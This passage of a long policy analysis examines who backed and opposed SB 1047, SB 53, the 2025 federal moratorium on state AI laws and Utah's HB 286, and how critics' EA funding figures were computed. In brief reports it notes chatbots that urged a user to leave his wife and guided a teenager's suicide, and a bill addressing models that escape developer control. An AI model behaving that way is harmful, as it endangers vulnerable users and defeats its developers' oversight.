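The Senate's final list of supporters, from October, consists of the 41 names that the Senate Judiciary Committee had recorded by April, plus the Latino Community Foundation and the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce. Senate staff evidently carried the names forward from one analysis to the next and missed most of the groups that joined later. For example, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which dates from June, includes the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) among 39 supporters, but the Senate's October list omits it. CalMatters' tracker adds Consumer Watchdog, the TechEquity Collaborative and the American Economic Liberties Project. Senate staff also recorded the Los Angeles chamber as both a supporter and an opponent.

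The sponsors' list errs the other way. It names no AI safety groups apart from the sponsors, although 13 others had registered, and presumably includes them under "non-profit organizations". It names SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the National Organization for Women and ParentsTogether. It even counts the state legislature and 77 percent of California voters as coalition members. Supporters and opponents had agreed on the wording of the poll that Alexander cites, which found a smaller majority, 62 to 25.

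Only the Iron Workers, the Latino Community Foundation and the start-up Imbue appear on both lists. Together, the lists name 51 organizations, of which 14 (27 percent) are AI safety groups and five are unions. An opponent who relied on the Senate's list could sincerely believe that safety groups and small technology firms made up nearly the whole coalition, while a reader of the press release could just as sincerely think they had hardly any part in it.

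### Why labor joined

SAG-AFTRA's reasons had little to do with extinction. According to Alexander, the union's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom made it sound as though its members objected to AI copying their voices and taking their jobs. He adds that the people in show business who signed a later open letter showed more interest in existential risk. They may have been a different and more worried group than the union's leadership.

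The sponsors' release lists SEIU and the state labor federation as supporters but doesn't give their reasons. One possible reason is the bill's whistleblower clauses, which barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who took evidence of a violation to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. A union could want those protections whatever it thought about superintelligence. Union officials would also have been familiar with the sponsors' argument about unaccountable corporations. These are inferences from the bill, though, and the unions may have had other motives.

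The Center for AI Safety Action Fund deliberately welcomed such allies. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, told KQED that people could support SB 1047 without finding it plausible that an AI would wake up and kill everyone.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, thought the alliance was opportunistic. In a passage Alexander quotes, Ball argues that Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members late in the fight. He says these members knew little about catastrophic risk and some dismissed it altogether. He thought they would have backed anything that "hurts AI".

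There is good evidence that the bill's sponsors recruited public supporters. On their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, they asked creators and influencers to post short videos urging Newsom to sign, and offered talking points, a draft script and feedback. Journalists who wanted to interview the actors Sean Astin or Mark Ruffalo had to write to an address at the Center for AI Safety. A video made from a sponsor's script is poor evidence that its maker formed an opinion independently.

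The unions' support can't all have come from the campaign to recruit influencers, because the Iron Workers had registered their support by April and SEIU by June, and the appeal to influencers went out in September, when Newsom had two weeks left to decide. Finding allies is also part of a sponsor's job. It would have been astroturfing if the sponsors had hidden their role, but the campaign page told creators to contact "the sponsoring organizations of SB1047".

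Ball's complaint that the actors would support any bill against AI is partly convincing, because SB 1047 did nothing about their main grievance. Alexander, who wanted the actors' help, read their union's letter in much the same way. The complaint is unconvincing when applied to the Iron Workers, who don't favor whatever hurts AI because they belong to the building trades, which want data-center work.

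Even where Ball is right, his argument counts against the label, because if the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI, they weren't effective altruists. Ball himself distinguished the AI safety movement from the unions. He described the movement as techno-optimist and mostly friendly to science, and warned it against an "unholy alliance" with them.

People on the movement's side also saw the unions as outsiders. After the veto, Rob Wiblin, a host of the EA-aligned podcast *80,000 Hours*, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for a broader bill that addressed the concerns of unions and actors. Alexander said that a year earlier he would have expected the left to refuse such an alliance.

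### The actor with EA ties

One actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, does fit the label, at least according to a friend. Alexander calls him "a long-time effective altruist" and one of a few people in show business who had been consistent allies. He also notes that Gordon-Levitt is married to Tasha McCauley, who voted to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023 and sat on the board of a British EA charity.

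Alexander's description is strong evidence, because he had no reason to use the word as an insult, but it isn't self-identification. The marriage is a personal connection, which fits none of the five grades. A spouse's board seat may explain how somebody came across an idea, but it can't establish what he believes. The sponsors claimed the support of more than 180 artists, so even several effective altruists among them would be little evidence about the rest. Alexander was also pleased to have Adam McKay's support. McKay directed *Don't Look Up*, a film about people ignoring an approaching comet, and Alexander recalled that AI safety advocates had praised it as a good metaphor for their own situation, whether or not McKay had intended one.

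### An equally mixed opposition

The Senate's final analysis lists more than 150 opponents of the bill. Most are start-ups, and the others include business associations, Y Combinator, free-market groups such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute and ALEC Action, and London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, although some critics had called it a plot by large AI companies to shut out competitors. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic came to favor it after Wiener adopted several of the company's amendments.

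Prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce's news service, reported on a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren said she favored rules against demonstrable risks but feared that this bill would create needless risks for the public and the economy. CalChamber also cited Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who argued that a "kill switch" would deprive students and researchers of models they needed. The Assembly committee's staff had answered a similar objection in June, saying that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled, so a downloaded copy would have no such switch.

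Alexander quotes a complaint that Li's article didn't disclose her start-up's backing from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that led the public campaign against the bill. By the standard used here for the bill's supporters, that backing is direct funding. It was worth disclosing, but it doesn't show that the firm told Li what to write. Pelosi, Breed and ALEC Action also opposed the bill, and no one would infer from this that they belonged to one movement. Opponents who called every supporter of SB 1047 an effective altruist made that same inference from shared support for the bill.

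### The votes and the veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 despite the label. The Senate first passed the bill on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. These figures are from the official record. Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, probably from a count taken before absent members had added their votes. Opposition in the Senate grew over the summer, and two senators who had voted for the bill in May, Josh Becker and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, voted against it in August. The tallies can't show whether talk of effective altruism contributed to that, and months of industry lobbying is an obvious alternative explanation.

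Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, even though a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also said it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. The message contains no argument about effective altruism, the sponsors or their funders.

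Newsom sided with the bill's supporters on the main question. He wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He probably wouldn't have written that if he thought a fringe movement had invented AI risk.

Alexander didn't believe that Newsom's veto message gave his real reasons. He suspected the influence of wealthy opponents, chiefly Ron Conway, an investor who had helped organize the technology industry against an attempt to recall Newsom in 2021, but also Tan and the investor Reid Hoffman. This is a guess about Newsom's motives, but if it is right, Tan's access to the governor hurt the bill more than his remark about EA did.

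### SB 53 in 2025

In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which had weaker requirements for developers than SB 1047, and Newsom signed it that year. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish their safety frameworks. The law also protects whistleblowers. Amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

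Two of the three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, stayed on, and the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists TechEquity Action, Secure AI Future and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, as supporters. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* adds SEIU, Tech Oversight California, Anthropic and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body.

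The ten named organizations are one union, one children's group, two AI safety groups, one company and five others. None is a women's group, and none has effective altruism in its name. Anthropic's early funding from EA donors is well documented. If both AI safety groups also had EA funding, the total would be three. All ten shared a position with effective altruists. These proportions are less reliable than those for SB 1047, because the ten are examples from a longer list. CalMatters also mentions several unnamed groups that fear AI could go rogue, so the true proportion of AI safety groups is probably higher.

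The clearest changes in the coalition are that a large children's organization joined and that Anthropic openly endorsed SB 53, whereas it had only judged SB 1047 good on balance. Anthropic still preferred federal rules but didn't want to wait for them. The Senate passed SB 53 without a dissenting vote in May, and the Assembly passed it 45 to 7 in September. Business groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it as they had opposed SB 1047. But Encode told CalMatters that this time the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

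## 2025: the vote against a ban on state AI laws, and the theory of a billion-dollar network

In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, after state officials of both parties objected. Four months later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had caused Americans' distrust of AI, and that effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion on it. The grants he was referring to are real and large, but few of the people who defeated the ban had any known connection to them.

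### Who opposed the ban

House Republicans put the ban into their budget bill in May. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* describes it as a ten-year moratorium on state and local enforcement of laws that specifically target AI. Senate rules restrict what a budget bill may contain, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition of federal funding. Samara Gorton, a teenage advocate, attacked one version in Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*. It would have barred states that took new money for AI infrastructure from enforcing their AI safety laws until 2030.

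State officials wrote to Congress in large numbers, and wrote again when the idea came back in the autumn.

| Who signed | When (2025) | How many | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | May | 40 | Both |
| State legislators, from all 50 states | June | 260 | Both |
| Governors | June | 17 | Republican |
| State attorneys general, against a second attempt | November | 36 | Both |

The governors are the hardest to explain as part of an EA network. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led their letter, which asked Republican leaders to drop the Republican-written measure. The attorneys general based their argument on consumer protection. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that they called a broad moratorium "irresponsible" while Congress was failing to act. The Democrats who signed included Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic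 are based.

The ban was so broad that it drew opposition from people who had never agreed on what an AI law should contain, because each group could lose a law it already had. The ban threatened a Colorado law against AI discrimination in housing, employment and education, as Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) explains. It also threatened California's rules on disclosing training data. The second attempt at a ban put SB 53 at risk as well, the California law on catastrophic risk that Newsom had signed in September.

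Gorton's objection was about children. She wrote that New York had just passed laws on AI-generated sexual images of minors and on AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or lovers), and that there were no federal laws to replace them. She cited a New Jersey girl whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of her, and a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after "falling in love" with an AI companion. More than 100 organizations, including a union of Google employees, signed a separate letter against the ban in May, and the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters also opposed the ban.

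The final vote overstates the opposition to the ban. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once he saw that it would lose. Senators did not want to be on the losing side, so the 99 votes don't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

### Marsha Blackburn's reasons

Cruz lost because Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against him. Two days before the vote, she had agreed to a compromise that would ban state laws for five years, with exceptions for those on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. She backed out of the compromise the next day, saying the new wording could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives".

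Blackburn had held these views for some time. Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, which reprints an article from the conservative magazine National Review, quotes her on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on the copying of creators' voices and likenesses without consent, neither of which involves the risk of extinction. She had introduced the NO FAKES Act, a bill against such copying, the year before. Musicians are an important constituency in Tennessee, which had already passed a law to protect their voices. A federal ban might have made that law unenforceable.

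Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep the ban. He and Blackburn, both Republicans, were co-sponsors of the NO FAKES Act, which covers copied voices, but they evidently disagreed about whether states should be free to regulate AI.

### What EA-funded groups did

Some of the groups that fought the ban had received money from donors whom critics count as effective altruists. One was the Future of Life Institute. Its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, told National Review that Trump's base was "a cornerstone" of the movement and that the breadth of the opposition surprised technology lobbyists. Kleinman had an interest in making the coalition look broad, but the letters are evidence that it was. The magazine also interviewed Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican communications strategist who runs the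 Alliance for Secure AI.

Anthropic also lobbied against the ban, according to a Semafor report discussed in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast* (Mowshowitz, 2025). The reporter doubted that the lobbying would make much difference, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares Anthropic's worries about AI, agreed that the company couldn't substantially affect the bill.

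These groups probably helped to coordinate the campaign, since they had full-time AI policy staff and most state officials did not. But there is no sign that they recruited the governors, and attorneys general have reason to defend their own power to enforce the law without prompting from a philanthropist.

In some cases, agreement with AI safety groups extended beyond the ban. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing where parents described how their children had been driven to suicide, and he and Democratic colleagues proposed letting people sue over harm from AI. He also proposed a Department of Energy program to evaluate AI risks, which was close to what AI safety groups had requested. Hawley's tie is therefore of the weakest grade, a shared position.

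### Sacks's theory

Sacks had made a similar charge in the spring, while the ban was still before Congress. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he warned Republicans that when Barack Obama shared claims about AI and job losses, it was "part of an influence operation". He wrote that "Effective Altruist" billionaires had organized it, and that people who repeated the claims uncritically might be falling for "an astroturfed campaign".

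Mowshowitz replied that fear of unemployment has nothing to do with effective altruism. He pointed out that Sacks and his co-hosts on the All-In podcast also expected large job losses and repeatedly conceded that AI poses an existential risk. In his view, they used "doomer" for anyone skeptical of technology, whether that person worried about jobs, ethics or extinction. Mowshowitz was one of the people under attack and his tone is angry, but Andreessen had used the word in much the same way in his 2023 essay.

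Sacks stated the theory most fully in November 2025. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks said "propaganda money" had manufactured public distrust of AI. As evidence, Sacks cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. He also cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic* and has spent years mapping the groups that warn of AI catastrophe.

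A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, told Roytburg that the organization saw enormous potential in AI and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. A spokesperson's description of their own employer is weak evidence, but Weiss-Blatt's figures can be checked.

Later that month, 36 attorneys general urged congressional leaders to reject a new moratorium, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Trump had openly backed this second attempt, but Congress didn't pass it, and in December he signed his executive order against state AI laws instead. Sacks's theory didn't win over the state officials who had beaten the first ban, if that was his aim.

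### How Weiss-Blatt reached $1 billion

Weiss-Blatt's first published total was half a billion dollars. In *2023*, a review of the year for Techdirt, she explained that it came from public data on the websites of EA organizations and in two databases of their grants, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. It covered money given since 2014, mainly by Open Philanthropy. The other funders were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund.

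She was careful to count only grants meant to reduce existential and similar risks from advanced AI, and left out grants for work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labor market. Her total therefore excludes money for malaria nets and for the ethics researchers whom other critics had grouped with EA.

The step from half a billion to a billion dollars is less careful. In a post on X, preserved on a page of links called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt discussed two summaries of the grant data, which totaled $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it gives $1.165 billion or $1.548 billion, which she rounded down to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. "Over $1 billion" is therefore arithmetically correct, but the Future of Life Institute alone accounts for 57 or 43 percent of the total, depending on the summary.

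Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute that money in cryptocurrency in 2021. The institute can save the gift or use it for its other subjects, which include nuclear war, so the gift isn't the same as spending on AI. Weiss-Blatt had also written in 2023 that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90 percent of the institute's funds. If that were true of a period that included Buterin's gift, Musk would have had to give about $6 billion, so the 90 percent must apply to other years.

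The original half-billion-dollar total has smaller problems. Grant databases record money promised, which may not all have been paid. When the FTX Future Fund's staff resigned in November 2022, they said the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. Open Philanthropy has also given money to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes its own grants, so some money may be counted twice unless Weiss-Blatt removed the duplicates. Correcting either one probably wouldn't change the picture much.

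Membership in the network is harder to define. Roytburg says at one point that Weiss-Blatt documents hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or moratoriums, and at another that her map ranges from university labs to nonprofits and blogs, which use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. A lab that studies how to make AI systems reliable may have no position on a moratorium. Membership doesn't seem to require a grant, either. In a December 2025 Techdirt article (listed on the same author page as Weiss-Blatt 2026, *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*), Weiss-Blatt describes Stop AI, a protest group in Oakland, California, as volunteers with hardly any money, unlike the rest of the "AI existential risk" ecosystem.

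People inside the field make inclusive lists too. *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* describes a website that lists organizations, people and resources, including blogs and podcasts, to help newcomers find their way around the field. Because the entries don't all belong to one enterprise, counting them would overstate the size of a campaign. A better measure would be each organization's annual spending and number of employees. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt to establish both for every group in the field, using almost entirely public information.

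### How the Bull Moose Project reached $5.9 billion

In spring 2026 the Bull Moose Project published a far larger figure. Its *About Us* page describes it as an "America First" advocacy group organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. The group complains of "dark money", but 501(c)(4) groups don't have to name their own donors publicly.

Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* says that EA donors and people connected with Anthropic have already deployed $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. About 86 percent of the total in the title has therefore not been spent. Much of the pledged money depends on Anthropic's seven co-founders selling shares and keeping their promise to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

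The $5.9 billion covers six years of left-of-center political causes, nonprofit grantmaking, lobbying and dark money, not just AI, according to Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), an article about the group Humans First. The largest identifiable part is $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, or 66 percent. That is nearly everything Coefficient has given to all its causes, which Wikiwand's *Coefficient Giving* lists as global health, scientific research, pandemic preparedness, AI and farm animals. InfluenceWatch, which tracks political funding, puts Coefficient's total since the founding of the Open Philanthropy Project at just over $4 billion, so it is hard to see how $3.9 billion of it could fall within six years.

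Aiden Buzzetti, president of the Bull Moose Project, goes further than the summary in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*. He says that EA groups spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". This is false of a grant for malaria nets. It is also an odd description of Coefficient's Abundance and Growth Fund, a three-year, $120 million grant program. Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, examines the fund as part of a network with money from Michael Bloomberg and the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen.

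Political giving makes up a little over $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. According to the summary, 99.8 percent of it went to Democrats, but the press release gives the same percentage for a different group of donors, Anthropic's founders, board and employees. Some of the $611 million came from Reid Hoffman, who opposed SB 1047, the bill at the center of the biggest state fight over AI regulation in 2024.

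If grants and political giving don't overlap, they leave about $1.4 billion that the summary doesn't itemize.

| Figure | Period | What it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (Weiss-Blatt) | 2014 to 2023 | EA funders' grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, including technical research |
| $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion (Weiss-Blatt) | From 2014 | Two summaries of such grants, each with the Future of Life Institute's $665 million added |
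| $5.9 billion (Bull Moose) | Six years | Grants for many causes, political donations, lobbying and other spending |
| $37.8 billion (Bull Moose) | Future | Pledges |

None of these figures covers AI policy advocacy alone. Even if all of Weiss-Blatt's higher total fell within Bull Moose's six years, it would be about 26 percent of the $5.9 billion. Grants made since her count would raise that share, perhaps by a lot. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile account, says six EA-aligned grantmakers paid out $1.25 billion in 2025 alone.

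Much of the AI money pays for technical research. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, gives the example of Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped start. In her total, Weiss-Blatt counts a grant to Redwood the same way as a grant to a lobbying group.

Only partial figures are available for policy work. The grants to RAND, CSET and the Horizon fellows that Politico reported in 2023 total about $115 million, which would be 23 percent of Weiss-Blatt's first half billion dollars if she counted all of it. They paid for research and for advisers in government offices. Sacks's theory depends on spending on advertising and public campaigns, which would be separate from these grants.

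### From paying for a group to directing it

Sacks argues that EA donors fund the groups that warn about AI, that they therefore direct what those groups say, and that the public's worry is therefore manufactured. The maps support the claim about funding, at least for specialist organizations.

Techdirt reports that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 percent of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. For years hardly anyone else would pay researchers to think about AI catastrophe. A senator who wanted an expert on the subject was likely to meet someone whose salary, fellowship or laboratory was funded by a handful of donors, and the senator might not know it. Weiss-Blatt was right to publish the information about this funding and to argue that it makes the experts' agreement less impressive than it looks.

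There is also some evidence that funders direct the groups they support. The strongest is a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns about the harms of technology. Weiss-Blatt quotes the grant's stated purpose as policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community". A funder that pays for cohesion in messaging wants groups to say similar things. The Washington Examiner also reports the Bull Moose Project's claim that the network hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". This proves little about who sets the policy, because groups of every kind hire lobbyists from the party in power.

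Members of the field disagree about what they want, which one wouldn't expect if a few donors directed all of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, has quarreled with Coefficient over halting AI development. Mowshowitz says that neither Open Philanthropy nor Anthropic has ever advocated a pause, and that a pause would damage or destroy Anthropic. Tallinn, Buterin and Moskovitz are also separate donors with separate priorities, and adding their gifts into one total doesn't mean they decide together how to give.

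The same reasoning would count against the industry's own spokesmen. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* records that Nathan Leamer, who runs a group called Build American AI, told the New York Post about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" in a column that also used the Bull Moose figures. His group is backed by Leading the Future, the super PAC network that OpenAI's president and Andreessen's firm help to finance, according to NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*. Leamer may well believe what he says, and so may a researcher with a grant from Coefficient.

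The claim about direction also doesn't apply to people who took no money. Neither map connects the 17 governors or Blackburn to an EA grant.

### Whether public concern was manufactured

The poll that Sacks cited is poor evidence for his theory because the gap it shows between Chinese and American views of AI is older than the campaign he blames. Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about AI's benefits and drawbacks in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out and more than a year before the open letters on extinction. In that survey, 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans thought the benefits were greater. In the 2024 survey, the figures were 83 and 39 percent. The gap therefore grew from 43 points to 44, and Americans became slightly more optimistic during the years when, according to his theory, propaganda was turning them against AI.

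EA donors were making AI grants well before 2021. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that their hundreds of millions of dollars went to elite institutions and to training specialists, and that they began trying to persuade the general public only recently.

People in other countries were just as doubtful. In the 2024 survey, 40 percent of Canadians and 36 percent of the Dutch saw more benefit than harm, although American donors had spent far less on persuading them. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) quotes Sacks himself saying at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that optimism about AI is "a lot lower" in Western countries generally. A cause that operates mainly in Washington and San Francisco can't easily explain Dutch opinion. Wealth might explain more of it. A Gallup survey mentioned in 404 Media's *‘The Code Is Already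 Copied Everywhere’* found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

Another series of polls gives Sacks more support. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, then rose to 52 percent by August 2023. It was 50 percent in 2025. Both open letters came out during that rise and received heavy press coverage. Around then, Robert Wiblin of *80,000 Hours* said that extinction fears had "largely won the public debate", a statement Techdirt somewhat fairly quotes against him.

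The public also began using ChatGPT during those months. Microsoft's chatbot told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife, students began to hand in AI-written essays, and Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike partly over AI. The letters may have added to the concern, but Pew's question doesn't distinguish their effect from that of everything else that happened.

The public's stated fears also differ from the donors' main message. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA and defends it, told Roytburg that people worry about "cheating, bias, job loss". The polls in Point of View's reprint also suggest this difference, but they date from September 2025, after years of advocacy, so they can't show where the concern began. In one, by the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, 91 percent of Americans wanted to prohibit chatbots from having sexual conversations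 with minors, and 90 percent wanted families to be able to sue. That support probably didn't depend on a campaign about extinction. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 82 percent of Republicans supported limits on what AI may do, but this result deserves more suspicion because the institute campaigns for such limits.

Weiss-Blatt's own work conflicts with Sacks's theory. In a 2026 article shown in Reletter's listing of her newsletter, *AI PANIC*, she reports a study that found doomsday warnings neither concern nor mobilize the public, and she writes that years of extinction narratives "failed to resonate". If she is right, the billion dollars can't have created the distrust by frightening people with extinction.

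Sacks could answer that the campaigners changed their message when the old one failed, and there is evidence that some did. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, complains about organizations that survey people to find which messages will turn them against AI, and cites a large study by a British group. Ng says he respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, but he objects to choosing arguments for their effect. His complaint is reasonable, though companies and political parties test messages the same way, and a message that works usually addresses a worry people already have.

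Donors may also reach the public through journalism. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* describes how the Tarbell Center pays, for up to two years, the salaries of reporters who cover AI at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian. The Dossier is partisan and calls these reporters stenographers, but readers ought to know who pays a reporter. Showing that the arrangement changed public opinion would require comparing these reporters' articles with their colleagues' coverage of the same subjects, and finding that people who read the Tarbell-funded articles trusted AI less. Neither Weiss-Blatt's sums nor Bull Moose's include such a measurement.

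## Early 2026: child-safety advocates and a Republican bill in Utah

Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. Two months later, the White House opposed HB 286, a Republican bill in Utah that would have made AI companies publish plans for protecting children from their chatbots. After the bill died, Jordan Schachtel, who runs the online publication The Dossier, wrote that groups tied to effective altruism had used child safety as a pretext to bring California-style regulation into a conservative state. The groups he named did work on and promote the bill, and one of them has clear EA ties. But he gave little weight to the parents and Republican officials who had their own reasons for regulating AI.

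### What the bill required

Doug Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, was a first-term state representative from Herriman. AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026) describes him as a former Google employee who made regulating the industry a centerpiece of his campaign for the state senate.

His bill's main duties applied to companies that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) required each company to write, publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks. The bill defined these as risks that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do so, for example, by helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon or by escaping its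 developer's control.

The bill also required a "child protection plan" from any company whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to be used by minors. The plan had to address chatbot behavior that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Companies had to report safety incidents to Utah's AI office within 15 days. The bill set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and it gave legal protection to employees who reported dangers. It let companies choose their own safeguards.

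At a committee hearing on January 27, Fiefia described how ChatGPT had guided 16-year-old Adam Raine in killing himself (Cabrera 2026). The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whose EA ties had come up in the fight over SB 1047, spoke in support of the bill. The committee approved it unanimously.

### Why legislative leaders dropped it

The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, says the administration is "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had spoken with Fiefia several times in the previous two weeks. According to Axios' source, they offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and one official said Fiefia could do nothing to satisfy him.

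The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside. It never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The bill had cleared only a House committee and still needed to pass both chambers, although Schachtel says it had reached "the edge of passage".

Legislative leaders gave several reasons for stopping. House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and that lawmakers needed more time to study it. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore said it departed from Utah's usual approach of regulating particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Republican leaders also worried that rules on development would drive companies abroad (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*).

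Schultz also mentioned national security, as did Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor. According to KUER (2026), McKell told reporters that the White House had raised the subject, but he didn't explain the concern when they asked. The objection is hard to understand because the bill excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact anything that might endanger national security. A remaining worry might be that Utah's AI office would receive confidential reports about the most advanced models.

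Melissa McKay, a Utah child-safety campaigner, told Axios (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026) that the memo created enough "confusion and conflicting opinions" to doom the bill. Schachtel also credits the White House with stopping it. The memo was probably decisive, since the House set the bill aside within days of it and Schultz said he could understand some of the administration's concerns. However, Cullimore's objection fits the way he had written Utah's earlier AI laws.

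None of these explanations mentions effective altruism, and neither does the memo. Schachtel's article came out after the session closed on March 6, so it can't have affected the outcome in Utah. It could still serve as a warning to Republicans in other states.

### Schachtel's case against the bill

In The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, Schachtel says activists in one Republican state after another find a legislator who is wary of AI, present regulation as protection for children, commission polls, hire well-connected local Republicans, and move quickly before anyone asks who is paying. He regards the Utah campaign as the state-level version of Humans First, the populist group he attacks in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*.

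His main argument about the bill is that a law about children wouldn't single out developers by their revenue and the computing power they use. He concludes that child safety was "window dressing" for a compliance system that would benefit Anthropic and give the EA network more power.

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* identifies Schachtel as a policy advisor to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that supports Trump's AI agenda. According to a news report quoted by the blogger Currier, the group planned to spend at least $100 million in 2026, partly to promote White House guidelines that would block state AI laws. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, leads the group with David Sacks's approval. It is unclear whether Schachtel already held the post when he wrote about Utah. Transformer also has an interest in the dispute,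 and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. These connections are good reasons to check what both say, and most of Schachtel's claims about Utah can be checked.

### The $10,000 donation

On January 14, Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* confirms the date and the amount. Schachtel notes that Fiefia introduced HB 286 five days later and says the timing "was not a coincidence".

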